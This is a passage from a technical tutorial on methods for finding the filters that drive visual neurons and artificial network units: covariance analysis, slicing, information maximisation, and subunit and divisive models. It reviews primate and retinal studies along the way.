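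As noted earlier, the fourth unit's average contains no trace of its second filter, but that filter has the largest eigenvalue in the unit's covariance.

Neither method reveals anything about the unit in the last row, which responds with 2 if the product $x_1x_2x_3$ is positive and 0 if it is negative. Given any two of these coordinates, the response depends on the sign of the third, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. Any two coordinates of the driving inputs therefore have the same distribution as in ordinary noise, and averages and covariances involve products of at most two coordinates. A third-order statistic does detect the dependence, since the response-weighted mean of $x_1x_2x_3$ is 0.51, compared with 0 for unweighted noise.

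### Telling outlying eigenvalues from chance

In a finite sample the eigenvalues of irrelevant directions scatter around 1. Random matrix theory, which describes the eigenvalues of large matrices with random entries, gives their approximate range for $N$ spikes and $d$ input entries:

$$\left(1 - \sqrt{d/N}\right)^2 \quad \text{to} \quad \left(1 + \sqrt{d/N}\right)^2$$

With $d = 48$ entries and $N = 950$ spikes, chance fluctuations produce eigenvalues from 0.60 to 1.50. A filter typically produces an eigenvalue outside this range only if it changes the variance by more than $\sqrt{d/N}$, which is 22% here. A weaker filter typically can't be distinguished from chance, even though it does affect the unit.

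For graded responses, $(\sum r_i)^2 / \sum r_i^2$ roughly takes the place of $N$, so 100,000 responses of a rectified unit count as about 32,000 spikes. For a 32 × 32 colour image, which has 3,072 entries, a filter then has to change the variance by about 31% to stand out. Subtracting the mean response before weighting lowers this threshold to about 26%. For larger images, the size of the covariance matrix is also an obstacle. The matrix for a 224 × 224 colour image has more than 11 billion distinct entries.

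Experimenters usually estimate the range of chance eigenvalues from their own data. Physiologists shift the spike train in time by a random amount, which breaks its relation to the stimulus but preserves the pattern of intervals between spikes. For an artificial unit that receives independent inputs, shuffling the responses among the inputs is enough. Repeating the analysis on many such copies gives a range for the largest eigenvalue, the second largest and so on. Eigenvalues have to be compared rank by rank because the largest of many chance eigenvalues is nearly always above 1.

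The test proceeds in rounds. If the real eigenvalues fall outside the shuffled range, the experimenter accepts the direction with the most deviant eigenvalue as relevant, removes it from every input, and repeats the comparison in the remaining space. The test stops when the remaining eigenvalues are consistent with chance. Samengo and Gollisch explain that each round needs a new range because the chance scatter depends on the number of dimensions left.

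Shuffling does not work for noise that is radially symmetric but not Gaussian. Samengo and Gollisch illustrate the problem with inputs on the surface of a 20-dimensional sphere and a unit that responds when the outputs of its two filters are large. Every input has a squared length of 20, so a large component along the filters leaves less for the other 18 directions. Their variance falls to about 0.8, and the two relevant eigenvalues must therefore average about 2.8. An experimenter who expected irrelevant eigenvalues to equal 1 would conclude that all 20 directions mattered.

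The irrelevant directions still share a common eigenvalue, so relevant ones can be recognised because their eigenvalues differ from it. Samengo and Gollisch test for such differences by rotating each driving input by a random amount within the space under test, keeping its length. With 5,000 spikes, the two relevant eigenvalues were obvious by eye. With 50 spikes, the spectrum showed no clear gap, but the rotation test still identified two filters.

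### Excitatory and suppressive directions

A raised variance means that the unit responds more when a filter's output is far from zero, whatever its sign. Physiologists call such a direction excitatory. A lowered variance means that strong outputs of either sign reduce the response, and physiologists call such a direction suppressive.

These labels are reliable only for directions perpendicular to the average. Consider a unit that divides the signal from one filter by the signal from another:

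$$r = \frac{\max(0, x_1)^2}{1 + x_2^2}$$

The variance about the weighted mean is 0.45 along $x_1$ and 0.53 along $x_2$. Both are well below 1, but $x_1$ drives the unit and $x_2$ suppresses it. The variance along $x_1$ is low because nearly all the driving inputs lie in a fairly narrow band on the positive side. The weighted mean points along $x_1$, which shows that $x_1$ is excitatory. Removing that component from the inputs leaves $x_2$ as the only direction with lowered variance, and it is then correctly labeled suppressive.

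The size of an eigenvalue is also a poor measure of a filter's strength. Adding a constant 8 to the model complex cell's response leaves its selectivity unchanged, but raises the mean response from 2 to 10 and lowers the variance along each filter from 2 to 1.2. Filters that strongly influence a neuron with a high resting rate can therefore have eigenvalues that barely stand out.

### Why eigenvectors are not the filters

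The covariance determines a subspace, and the eigenvectors are only one set of axes for it. They are always perpendicular to each other, while the filters that a unit combines need not be. Suppose that a unit adds the squares of two filters of length 1 at an angle of 60°:

$$r = (w_1 \cdot x)^2 + (w_2 \cdot x)^2$$

Its mean Hessian is $2(w_1w_1^{\mathsf T} + w_2w_2^{\mathsf T})$, whose eigenvectors point along $w_1 + w_2$ and $w_1 - w_2$. The weighted variances along them are 2.5 and 1.5. Neither eigenvector is one of the filters used to build the unit, but both would look as convincing as those filters when displayed as images.

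When two relevant eigenvalues are equal, even the axes are arbitrary. For the model complex cell, every direction in the plane of the two filters has variance 2, so sampling error alone determines which perpendicular pair the calculation returns. Two halves of the same recording can produce different patterns that span the same plane. Samengo and Gollisch therefore check a result by projecting each true filter onto the space spanned by the recovered eigenvectors. In their simulations, each filter coincided with its projection, although the filters did not match the eigenvectors one by one. A researcher who knows the weights of an artificial unit can make the same comparison.

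Equal eigenvalues suggest that the response doesn't change when the input rotates within the subspace. In complex cells and the fly's visual neurons, pairs of filters with equal eigenvalues are similar patterns offset by a quarter cycle, and mixtures of the two produce the pattern at any position in its cycle.

Identifying the individual filters requires information beyond the covariance. For some retinal cells, the inputs that drive the cell form separate clusters within the relevant subspace, and physiologists have used these clusters to propose filters that correspond to separate pathways. Another way to choose among equivalent sets of filters is to fit a subunit model, which assumes that the unit applies a nonlinear step to the outputs of many similar filters and then sums the results.

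### Filter counts in the visual cortex

Rust and colleagues report that when Touryan and colleagues probed cat complex cells with random bars, covariance analysis revealed two excitatory filters for most cells and no suppressive filters. This result agrees with the standard model.

Rust and colleagues found many more filters in the macaque. They recorded from 18 simple and 41 complex cells, and showed each cell 8 to 32 parallel bars at its preferred orientation. Each bar was randomly black or white, and a new set appeared every 10 milliseconds for 15 to 80 minutes. An input was the last 16 frames, so 32 bars made 512 entries. The analysis included only cells with at least 50 spikes per entry. These cells averaged 229 spikes per entry, or about 55,000 spikes each.

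One simple cell had three excitatory filters in addition to its average, all preferring the same direction of motion, and four suppressive filters preferring the opposite direction. A complex cell had a weak average, seven excitatory filters and seven suppressive ones. Of the 59 cells, 41 had suppressive filters, and direction-selective complex cells had the most.

That complex cell's 15 filters, counting the average, would make 32,768 combinations even with only two bins per output, too many to estimate the full nonlinearity directly. Rust and colleagues instead examined pairs of filters. Combinations that produced equal firing rates formed ellipses, which suggested a weighted sum of squares. They pooled the excitatory and suppressive outputs separately in this way, then measured the firing rate as a function of the two pooled signals. In cells with suppressive filters, strong suppression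 reduced the response to the strongest excitation by 63% on average, and acted mainly by dividing the response instead of subtracting from it.

Playing the filters back to the cells was a more direct test. One complex cell responded strongly to a movie of its sixth excitatory filter, as the larger model predicted, whereas the standard two-filter model predicted only a weak response. Adding the cell's strongest suppressive filter to a movie of its strongest excitatory filter lowered the response. These results are better evidence than the eigenvalues alone that the extra filters matter, because the experimenters chose the stimuli after the analysis and could have found no effect.

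Several artefacts can produce extra eigenvalues. A neuron cannot fire again immediately after a spike, and this pause is known to create false suppressive filters in the covariance. Bursts of spikes could create false excitatory ones. Rust and colleagues argue that both kinds of false filter should appear as delayed copies or time derivatives of the strongest excitatory filters, a pattern they almost never saw. They also simulated small eye movements and concluded that these could account for few of the filters.

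Black-and-white noise is another possible source of false filters, because it lacks radial symmetry. Suppose two pixels are each +1 or −1 at random, and a unit squares the output of its single filter, $(1, 1)$. The unit responds only when the pixels match, so the inputs that drive it have no variance along $(1, -1)$. This looks like a second, powerfully suppressive filter. The artefact shrinks as the filter covers more entries. For a squared filter with equal weights on $m$ entries, the false reduction in variance is $2/m$, or 4% for 50 entries. At 229 spikes per entry, chance eigenvalues range from about 0.87 to 1.14, so a 4% reduction would fall within the chance range. The artefact is therefore an unlikely explanation for strong suppressive filters in cells with broad receptive fields, but it is harder to rule out in cells with small ones.

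The number of spikes probably explains much of the difference between the cat and macaque results. The random-matrix estimate implies that a filter must change the variance by more than about 14% to be detected with 50 spikes per entry, and by more than about 7% with 229 spikes per entry. Rust and colleagues confirmed in their data that longer recordings reveal more filters, and they described their counts as lower bounds. They do not rule out a difference between the species.

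A cell with many filters need not have many kinds of component. In a typical complex cell, the two strongest filters were concentrated in the middle of the receptive field and the weaker ones near the edges. Rust and colleagues reproduced this arrangement by simulating a cell with five copies of the standard two-filter model, each shifted slightly in space. The components all had the same simple shape, and the elaborate patterns near the edges appeared only in the eigenvectors.

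The choice of stimulus also affects how strongly each filter appears to act. Felsen, Touryan and colleagues (2005) compared neurons' sensitivity to the same visual features in natural images and in random stimuli, and found that complex cells, but not simple cells, were markedly more sensitive in natural images. A filter that appears weak in an experiment with random stimuli may therefore have a stronger effect in ordinary vision.

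### Slicing the responses

Statisticians developed closely related methods for regression. In 1992 Ker-Chau Li used Stein's identity to show that the eigenvectors of the mean Hessian, which he called *principal Hessian directions*, reveal the directions on which a response depends. For Gaussian white noise, his matrix is $E[(r - E[r])\,xx^{\mathsf T}]$, which equals the response-weighted covariance about zero before division by the mean response, so it misses the same directions.

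Li's *sliced inverse regression*, published a year earlier, instead sorts the inputs by response, cuts the sorted list into slices, and computes the mean input in each slice. If the inputs are Gaussian and white, every slice mean lies in the relevant subspace, and the estimated filters are the directions along which the means vary.

Slicing can recover a filter that ordinary averaging cannot. For the curve $f(u) = u^3 - 3u$, the response-weighted average is zero, and so is the mean Hessian, because positive and negative curvature cancel. But the response exceeds 2 only when $u$ exceeds 2, so the mean input in the slice with the largest responses points along the filter. For a symmetric curve, the slice means are all zero, and the researcher has to compare the slices' covariances instead.

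The responses of a neuron that either fires or stays silent can be divided into only two slices, and the means of those slices contain the same information as the spike-triggered average. An artificial unit has graded responses, which can be divided into as many slices as the number of samples permits.

Recent theory studies how many samples are needed to find a filter when low-order statistics are uninformative. For a single-filter unit, Gérard Ben Arous, Reza Gheissari and Aukosh Jagannath defined the *information exponent* as the lowest order at which the response correlates with the filter output. For Gaussian noise, the orders correspond to the polynomials $u$, $u^2 - 1$, $u^3 - 3u$ and so on. The exponent is 1 if the average reveals the filter, 2 if the covariance is needed, and 3 for the curve $u^3 - 3u$. Alex Damian and colleagues later defined the *generative exponent* as the lowest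 information exponent that can be reached by first transforming the response. Slicing is one such transformation, and it lowers the exponent of $u^3 - 3u$ from 3 to 1.

For large inputs with $d$ entries, efficient methods can find the filter from a number of samples proportional to $d$ when the generative exponent $k$ is 1 or 2. When $k$ is 3 or more, broad classes of efficient algorithms need on the order of $d^{k/2}$ samples. The same scaling applies to finding several filters.

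No transformation lowers the exponent of $r = 1 + \text{sign}(x_1x_2x_3)$ below 3, because the response takes only two values and relabelling them adds no information. For a 32 × 32 colour image, $d$ is 3,072 and $d^{3/2}$ is about 170,000, and constant factors can make the actual requirement much larger.

Finding some of a unit's filters can make the others easier to find. Consider $r = x_1 + x_1x_2x_3$. The average points along $x_1$, and the mean Hessian is zero. After finding $x_1$, a researcher can keep only the inputs where it is positive. For these inputs, the response-weighted mean of $x_2x_3$ is about 0.80 instead of zero, so a covariance analysis reveals the other two directions. Theorists describe the difficulty of such a unit by its largest *leap*, the highest order needed at any step, given the directions already found.

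These sample requirements apply to methods that use only inputs and responses. Researchers who can compute the gradient of a smooth unit can avoid them, because the gradient lies in the relevant subspace at every input.

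## Natural inputs and fitted models with several filters

The averaging and covariance methods depend on Gaussian or nearly Gaussian noise. Experimenters often prefer photographs or recorded sounds because white noise, as Sharpee and colleagues note, drives neurons in the higher visual and auditory areas less effectively. Interpretability researchers mostly work with a network's responses to ordinary images or text. Such inputs are far from Gaussian. Whitening removes the correlations between pairs of entries but leaves every other kind of dependence, which can bias the estimated filter. The alternative is to fit a model by searching for the filters that best predict the responses.

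### Why whitening is not enough

Suppose that the inputs have mean zero and are already white, and that a single-filter unit has a filter $w$ of length 1 with output $u = w \cdot x$. The mean of all the inputs with a given filter output is

$$E[x \mid u] = u\,w + g(u)$$

where $g(u)$ is perpendicular to $w$. For Gaussian inputs $g(u)$ is zero. For other inputs it can be a pattern that tends to accompany certain values of $u$. The response-weighted average is then

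$$E[r\,x] = E[u f(u)]\,w + E[f(u)\,g(u)]$$

Whitening guarantees only that $E[u\,g(u)] = 0$. The second term is therefore zero if $f$ is a straight line, but if $f$ is curved, the estimate can include the accompanying pattern.

Suppose an image has two pixels. The first, $x_1$, is Gaussian with variance 1, and the second is $x_2 = (x_1^2 - 1)/2 + e$, where $e$ is independent Gaussian noise with variance 1/2. The second pixel tends to be bright when the first is far from grey in either direction. The pixels have equal variance and zero correlation, so whitening does not change them. The unit $r = \max(0, x_1)$ depends only on the first pixel, yet its average is (0.50, 0.20), which is 22° away from the true filter. If the unit responds only when $x_1$ exceeds 2, with $r = \max(0, x_1 - 2)$, the error grows to 50°.

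Covariance has a similar problem. Neighbouring parts of a photograph tend to have the same contrast, so a strong edge in one place makes strong edges nearby more likely. Suppose two input entries are independent Gaussian values multiplied by a shared contrast, whose square is 0.2 in half of the inputs and 1.8 in the other half. The entries are uncorrelated, and each has variance 1. A unit that squares the first entry responds mostly to high-contrast inputs, so the response-weighted variance of the second entry rises to 1.64, and an experimenter would mistake that entry for a second excitatory filter.

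Text inputs are no closer to Gaussian. A language model's vocabulary is finite, so its first layer can receive only a finite set of vectors at any position. For a deeper unit, an average over ordinary text can give weight to a direction the unit doesn't use, because that direction is correlated with the one it does use.

### A simulated simple cell

Sharpee and colleagues measured the bias using a model simple cell whose inputs were 30 × 30 patches of photographs. The cell had one filter and fired when the filter output, plus some noise, exceeded a threshold of 1.84 standard deviations. They weighted each patch by its exact firing probability to exclude sampling error in the spikes. They scored each estimate by its overlap with the true filter, defined as their dot product after both are scaled to length 1. The whitened average had an overlap of 0.14, compared with typically about 0.03 for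 two unrelated random filters of this size.

They then replaced the photographs with Gaussian noise that had the same covariance matrix, and whitening recovered the filter. Whitening also recovered the filter from photographs when they made the noise at the threshold about six times as large as the variation in the filter output, because the firing probability then rose almost linearly with that output. The bias therefore requires both non-Gaussian inputs and a curved response, as the formula above implies.

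Sharpee (2008), in *Comparison of objective functions for estimating linear-nonlinear models*, repeated the exercise with a second model cell and more methods. The table gives the overlaps and corresponding angles between the estimated and true filters. The least-squares and information searches used about 50,000 spikes.

| Method | First cell | Second cell |
|---|---|---|
| Whitened average | 0.14 (82°) | 0.25 (76°) |
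| Whitened average without low-variance directions | not reported | 0.80 (37°) |
| Least squares with a free curve | not reported | 0.98 (11°) |
| Maximum information | 0.92 (23°) | 0.98 (11°) |

Leaving out the low-variance directions greatly reduced the second cell's error, so much of that error was noise that whitening had amplified. Sharpee set aside a quarter of the data to choose which directions to drop. The resulting filter can still differ systematically from the true one, and its preferred stripe spacing is distorted more than its preferred orientation.

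### Maximally informative dimensions

The method in the last row of the table is called *maximally informative dimensions*. For a trial filter $v$, the experimenter computes $z = v \cdot x$ for every input and draws two histograms. $P_v(z)$ includes all the inputs, and $P_v(z \mid \text{spike})$ includes only those that led to a spike. The difference between them gives the information that the filter output carries about each spike, in bits:

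$$I(v) = \sum_z P_v(z \mid \text{spike}) \log_2 \frac{P_v(z \mid \text{spike})}{P_v(z)}$$

The method searches for the $v$ with the largest $I(v)$. Suppose a unit fires exactly when its filter output is in the top 5% of values. Along the true filter, the spike histogram is zero outside that 5% and, inside it, 20 times as high as the histogram for all inputs, so the information is $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3 bits. Tilting $v$ away from the true filter makes the outputs with and without spikes overlap, which lowers the information.

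No trial filter can carry more information than the whole input does, and the filter of a single-filter unit carries all of it, whatever the distribution of the inputs. To compute the gradient of $I(v)$, the experimenter compares, for each value of $v \cdot x$, the mean of all inputs with that value and the mean of those that led to a spike. If $v$ is the true filter, inputs with the same value were equally likely to cause a spike, so the two means agree. Any pattern that accompanies this filter output appears in both means and cancels, which removes the bias.

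There is no formula for the best $v$, so Sharpee and colleagues searched for it using gradient ascent combined with simulated annealing. Their algorithm climbed along the gradient but sometimes accepted a step that lowered the information, which helps it escape local maxima. It accepted such steps less often as the search went on. One of the presented images was a good enough starting point.

In another test, they simulated an auditory neuron with one filter of 500 entries and presented it with recordings of English and Russian speech. The spike-triggered averages from the two recordings differed from each other and from the true filter, because the recordings had different correlations. The most informative filter from each recording matched the true one almost perfectly. Repeating an analysis on a second set of natural inputs is a useful check when the true filter is unknown.

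The method extends to several filters by using joint histograms of their outputs. The experimenter adds filters until the information stops rising or reaches the total for the whole input. That total is the mean of $(r/\bar r)\log_2(r/\bar r)$ over the inputs, where $r$ is the response to an input and $\bar r$ is the mean response. A physiologist has to repeat each stimulus many times to estimate $r$, but a researcher can read it directly from an artificial unit.

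For a model complex cell with two filters, the best single filter carried about 60% of the information. This is weak evidence that one filter is a fair approximation, because natural images are so strongly correlated that even a random filter had a high probability of reaching 60%. The best pair carried 90%, which matched the two true filters within measurement error. The two filters have to be searched for jointly, because when a two-filter unit receives natural images, the most informative single direction can lie partly outside the relevant subspace.

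Joint histograms are also the method's main drawback, since a histogram for five filters with 20 bins each has 3.2 million cells. Sharpee concludes from simulations that maximizing information needs no more data than least squares, but in a later study of V1, Vintch and colleagues describe information methods as needing more data than covariance methods. The two judgements are compatible because Sharpee simulated a single filter and compared different methods.

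Maximizing information is also a form of *maximum likelihood*, the standard practice of choosing the model under which the recorded data are most probable. Let $y_t$ be the number of spikes after input $x_t$, with mean $\bar y$ and total $N$, and let a model with filter $v$ predict a mean count of $\lambda(v \cdot x_t)$. If the counts vary randomly around that mean as independent events would (a Poisson distribution), the log-likelihood is

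$$L = \sum_t y_t \ln \lambda(v \cdot x_t) - \sum_t \lambda(v \cdot x_t) + \text{constant}$$

The best binned curve for a given $v$ is $\lambda(z) = \bar y\,P_v(z \mid \text{spike})/P_v(z)$. Its predictions add up to $N$ for every $v$, so the second sum does not depend on $v$, and the first becomes $N \ln \bar y + N \ln 2 \cdot I(v)$. The filter with the most information is therefore the one with the highest likelihood, if the curve can take any shape.

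Sharpee shows that least squares with a free curve amounts to maximizing a closely related measure of the difference between the two histograms. In the limit of many spikes, maximizing information gives a smaller error in the filter, though the difference in the simulations was slight. Least squares suits the graded responses of an artificial unit. To use it, a researcher estimates the curve for each trial filter $v$ by binning, and looks for the filter whose bin means explain the most variance.

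### Energy and quadratic models

A researcher can avoid joint histograms by assuming a form for the nonlinearity. The *energy model*, which Edward Adelson and James Bergen proposed in 1985, generalises the two-filter complex cell. In the version with suppression it is

$$r = (k \cdot x)^2 + (k' \cdot x)^2 - (s \cdot x)^2 - (s' \cdot x)^2$$

where $k'$ and $s'$ are copies of the filters $k$ and $s$ with their stripes shifted by a quarter of a cycle. Only $k$ and $s$ have to come from the data, because each determines its partner.

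The *generalized quadratic model* allows any combination of squares and products:

$$r = f(x^{\mathsf T} A\,x + b \cdot x + c)$$

Here $A$ is a symmetric matrix, $b$ is a filter and $c$ is a constant. With $A = 0$ this is a single-filter model. Building $A$ from the four filters of the energy model reproduces that model. The expression inside $f$ is linear in $A$, $b$ and $c$, so fitting $A$ resembles a regression in which every product of two pixels is an extra input. If $f$ is an exponential and the spike counts are Poisson, the likelihood has no lower local maxima where a search could get stuck.

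The drawback is that $A$ has many unknowns, with 32,896 distinct entries for an input with 256 entries. Restricting $A$ to a few filters reduces the number to a few times 256 but makes false peaks possible. The eigenvectors of $A$ are also perpendicular by construction, so they have the same ambiguity as those of the response-weighted covariance.

Such a model can be fitted to non-Gaussian inputs, because the fit compares the predicted and actual responses to each input. However, the assumed nonlinearity must have roughly the correct form. Sharpee explains that a wrong form causes systematic errors in the filters when the inputs are natural, but not when they are Gaussian. A whitened average is an extreme case, since it amounts to fitting a straight line to a curved response.

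### Shifted copies of one filter

A common type of subunit model uses copies of one small filter at many positions:

$$r = f\Big(\sum_j p_j\, g(k \cdot x_j)\Big)$$

Here $x_j$ is the patch of the input around position $j$, $k$ is the shared filter, $g$ is the function applied to each filter output, such as a rectifier, and $p_j$ is the weight of position $j$. Convolutional networks, the standard type of vision network, also apply the filters in a layer at every position.

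If $g$ is a straight line, the shifted copies add up to one large filter, so the unit is single-filter. If $g$ is curved, each position with nonzero weight can add a direction to the relevant subspace, much as the shifted copies did in the cell that Rust and colleagues simulated.

The constraint also selects particular filters within the subspace. Replacing two localised, shifted copies of a filter with their sum and difference leaves the subspace unchanged, but the new pair are no longer shifted copies of each other, so the model excludes them. (An exception is a pattern of stripes that extends across the entire input, because mixtures of its shifted copies are shifted copies too.)

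Vintch, Movshon and Simoncelli (2015), in *A Convolutional Subunit Model for Neuronal Responses in Macaque V1*, fitted a model with an excitatory and a suppressive channel, each with its own filter, curve and position weights. The fit alternated between adjusting the curves and weights with the filters fixed and adjusting the filters by gradient descent. They compared this model with a single-filter model based on the spike-triggered average, the energy model, and the covariance model of Rust and colleagues. The data came from 52 cells recorded with random bars in the earlier study by Rust and colleagues, and 38 cells newly recorded with random pixels. Both stimuli were white noise, so the comparison does not test the models on natural images.

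The table gives the mean correlation between predicted and actual spike counts on data that the fit had not used.

| Model | Random bars | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Single filter | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Energy | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Covariance | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Subunit | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The correlations are low partly because spike counts in 25-millisecond bins vary widely from trial to trial. For 21 of the cells, Vintch and colleagues repeated the same noise 20 times and used the mean of 19 trials to predict the remaining one. The accuracy of this prediction is an approximate upper limit for any model. The subunit model did 76% as well as this prediction, and the covariance model did 49% as well.

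The covariance model performed worse mainly because it fitted chance fluctuations. On the bar data it predicted the responses used for fitting better than the subunit model did, but its performance on new responses was only 67% of its performance on the fitted ones, compared with 96% for the subunit model. Its filters each covered the full 16 × 16 input, while the subunit model's two filters were 8 × 8. Restricting the covariance model to the central 8 × 8 region did not solve the problem. Vintch and colleagues accept that with enough data the covariance model might do as well or better. It already scored slightly higher on the two bar-data cells they use as examples, with 0.56 against 0.55 for a simple cell and 0.47 against 0.42 for a complex one.

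Replacing the fitted curves $g$ with quadratic ones did not significantly change the predictions, so most of the gain came from sharing one small filter across positions. The fitted parts were also easy to interpret. The example simple cell had a nearly rectifying curve and position weights concentrated in a small area, while the complex cell had a nearly quadratic curve and more widely spread weights. The subunit model also best predicted how cells responded to stripes drifting in different directions, although every model predicted broader tuning than the cells had.

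Subunits can differ from one another. *Inference of nonlinear receptive field subunits with spike-triggered clustering* describes a maximum-likelihood method that sorts the inputs preceding spikes into overlapping clusters, each corresponding to a subunit. In macaque retinal ganglion cells, the subunits divided the receptive field into compact regions, which probably reflect input from groups of bipolar cells. The model accurately predicted responses to photographs that moved slightly, imitating the effect of small eye movements.

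### One filter divided by another

Cui, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Divisive suppression explains high-precision firing and contrast adaptation in retinal ganglion cells*, based the form of their model on the retina's wiring. They recorded the excitatory current entering mouse ganglion cells while a spot of light flickered over the receptive field, and modelled the current as a product:

$$r = f_E(w_E \cdot x)\; f_S(w_S \cdot x)$$

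The first factor is the excitation. The second is 1 when there is no suppression and falls below 1 when the recent light matches the suppressive filter or its negative. In the 13 cells, suppression lagged excitation by about 11 milliseconds.

The product predicted the currents better than a single-filter model and better than a model that subtracted the suppression. It did about as well as a model with the same two filters and an unrestricted two-dimensional nonlinearity, which has many more parameters.

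A covariance analysis with two filters was nearly as accurate as the divisive model, and its filters spanned the same subspace, but it did not reveal the division. The covariance filters were perpendicular and the divisive ones were not, so each covariance filter mixed excitation with suppression. A product of two curves accounted for 94% of the nonlinearity measured along the divisive filters, but the nonlinearity measured along the covariance filters did not separate in this way.

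Single-filter models fitted separately at low and high contrast had different filters, and the filter was larger at low contrast. A single-filter analysis can't explain this change, but the divisive model can. It predicted the currents at both contrasts with one set of parameters, and single-filter models fitted to its output showed the same change. At low contrast, the suppressive factor stays close to 1, so the excitatory filter determines nearly the whole response. At high contrast, the suppression cuts the response short. A second, fixed filter can therefore make a fitted single filter appear to change with the inputs.

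The equation is consistent with two mechanisms. Other neurons could inhibit the bipolar cells' terminals, or the terminals could run short of transmitter after strong activity. To distinguish between these, Cui and colleagues flickered a central spot and a surrounding ring independently. The spot supplied most of the excitation and the ring most of the suppression. Suppression caused by depletion should have the same spatial pattern as the excitation that causes the depletion, so the result suggests inhibition, although depletion may also contribute.

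### Predicting V1 responses to natural images

According to *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images*, many V1 neurons are neither simple nor complex cells, and the classical models of those two types often fail to predict responses to naturalistic images. In *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019) measured how far single-filter models fall behind deep networks. They showed two awake macaques 1,450 photographs and four sets of synthetic textures derived from them, each image for 60 milliseconds, and analysed 166 neurons with sufficiently reliable responses. They scored each model by the percentage of image-driven variance it explained, excluding trial-to-trial variability, on images not used for fitting.

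| Model | Explainable variance explained |
|---|---|
| Single filter on the pixels | 16.3% |
| Convolutional network with one layer | 34.5% |
| Bank of fixed striped filters and their energies | 45.6% |
| Convolutional network with three layers | 49.8% |
| Fifth convolutional layer of VGG-19 | 51.6% |

The single-filter model explained less than a third as much as the best model. The one-layer network, which has a structure similar to the subunit model of Vintch and colleagues, closed about half of that gap. The filter bank uses standard simple-cell and complex-cell responses as its inputs. Cadena and colleagues trained the one-layer and three-layer networks on the neurons' responses. VGG-19 was trained to recognise objects in photographs, and they fitted only a set of weights from VGG-19's activations to each neuron.

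That last model has the form $r = \exp(w \cdot \Phi(x) + b)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the vector of activations in the chosen layer. It is a single-filter model with activations in place of pixels, so the same neurons are much closer to having one filter in these coordinates than in pixels. VGG-19's first layer gave only 31%, and performance fell again after the fifth, so depth itself was not the reason for the better fit.

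The comparison depends on how the models were fitted as well as on their form. The VGG-19 model had 25,601 fitted parameters per neuron, and its score dropped from 52% to 33% without penalties that favoured few, smoothly arranged weights. The single-filter model had 1,601 parameters per neuron and was also fitted with penalties. A different curve or penalty might have raised its score somewhat.

Cadena and colleagues examined whether the networks improved predictions more for some kinds of neuron than for others. The filter bank's advantage over a single filter was larger for complex cells, as expected, but the networks' further advantage over the filter bank did not depend on whether a cell was simple or complex, or on how narrowly it was tuned to orientation. They suggested that the filter bank lacked a step common to most cells, such as *divisive normalization*, in which the pooled activity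 of many filters divides the output of each one.

*Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* tested this idea on the same 166 neurons. A model that learned which filters to include in the division outperformed a subunit model and closed about half of the remaining gap to the best network. A compact model can therefore describe much of what the deep networks had added, but it needs several filters for each neuron.

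Nguyen, Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating receptive fields of simple and complex cells in early visual cortex*, used natural images to measure how far individual neurons depart from a single filter. They fitted a subunit model to 168 neurons in the cat's visual cortex. Its curve leaves positive filter outputs unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a number $\alpha$, which can be written as

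$$g(u) = \frac{1 + \alpha}{2}\,u + \frac{1 - \alpha}{2}\,|u|$$

The first term adds up across positions to one large filter, and the second makes each position count separately. With $\alpha = 1$ only the single filter remains, and with $\alpha = 0$ the subunits are fully rectified. The fitted values of $\alpha$ formed a continuum across the neurons and agreed well with the usual test for simple and complex cells, which uses drifting stripes. One simple cell had an $\alpha$ of 0.8, which gives the first, linear term nine times the weight of the second. This cell's model has many filters, but a single filter approximates it closely.

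## Testing whether one filter is enough

A search for the best single filter always returns one, even if the unit has several, so an experimenter has to check the single-filter model's predictions to learn whether it is right.

| Test | Result that counts against one filter | Other causes to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Predict responses to new inputs | Errors remain that noise cannot explain | Too little data |
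| Add a second filter | Predictions for new inputs improve | An error in the first filter or its curve |
| Hold $w \cdot x$ fixed and vary the input in perpendicular directions | The response changes | An error in the estimate of $w$ |
| Change the distribution of inputs | The filter or the curve changes | Adaptation in a neuron, or a biased estimate |

A unit with two filters, one for each of two coordinates, shows how these tests can succeed or fail:

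$$r = \max(0, x_1) + \max(0, x_2)$$

For Gaussian white noise with variance 1, $E[r\,x] = (0.5, 0.5)$, so the response-weighted average points along (1, 1). The output of this apparent filter is $u = (x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{2}$, and the component perpendicular to the filter is $v = (x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt{2}$.

### Prediction on new inputs

A neuron responds differently each time it receives the same input. *Measuring the Performance of Neural Models* explains that this variability limits how closely even a perfect model can match the recorded responses. Physiologists call this limit a *noise ceiling* and estimate it by repeating inputs.

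Suppose each response is a repeatable part with variance $S$ plus independent noise with variance $N$. Two recordings of the same inputs then have a correlation of $S/(S+N)$. A perfect model's correlation with one recording is the square root of this because the model's predictions contain no noise, as *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex* points out. If the noise has three times the variance of the repeatable part, two recordings have a correlation of 0.25, and a perfect model has a correlation of 0.5 with one recording. A model with a correlation of 0.4 then has a corrected correlation of $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$, so it explains 64% of the repeatable variance.

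Nguyen and colleagues estimated the ceiling by using each of 20 repeats to predict the mean of the other 19. With the variances above, this method gives a ceiling of about 22%, slightly below the 25% of a single recording's variance that a perfect model would explain. All such estimates assume that the neuron behaves the same way across repeats, and *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* states this assumption explicitly. If the neuron drifts, the calculation counts the drift as noise, which lowers the ceiling and makes every model look better.

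An artificial unit with no random component always gives the same response to the same input, so the ceiling on prediction is 100%. Any shortfall comes from the form of the model or from errors in fitting it. Collecting more samples reduces the fitting errors, so a gap that persists as the sample grows is evidence that one filter is not enough.

For the two-rectifier unit, the best curve along (1, 1) is

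$$E[r \mid u] = \sqrt{2}\,\big[u\,\Phi(u) + \phi(u)\big]$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the bell curve at $u$ and $\Phi$ is the area below it to the left of $u$. This curve explains about 85% of the variance, compared with 73% for the best straight line, and no other single filter does better. A score of 85% would be outstanding for a neuron in the visual cortex, where the best model that Cadena and colleagues tested explained 52% of the repeatable variance. High explained variance therefore does not prove that a unit has one filter. Here the remaining 15% is entirely the effect of $v$, and no amount of data will remove it.

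The score also depends on the threshold. According to *Inferring hidden structure in multilayered neural circuits*, white-noise inputs with many entries all have nearly the same length, so they lie close to the surface of a sphere. A unit with one filter and a high threshold responds only to inputs in a small cap around that filter. A unit that adds several such signals can have several separate caps, and the average may point to a region between them where the unit doesn't respond.

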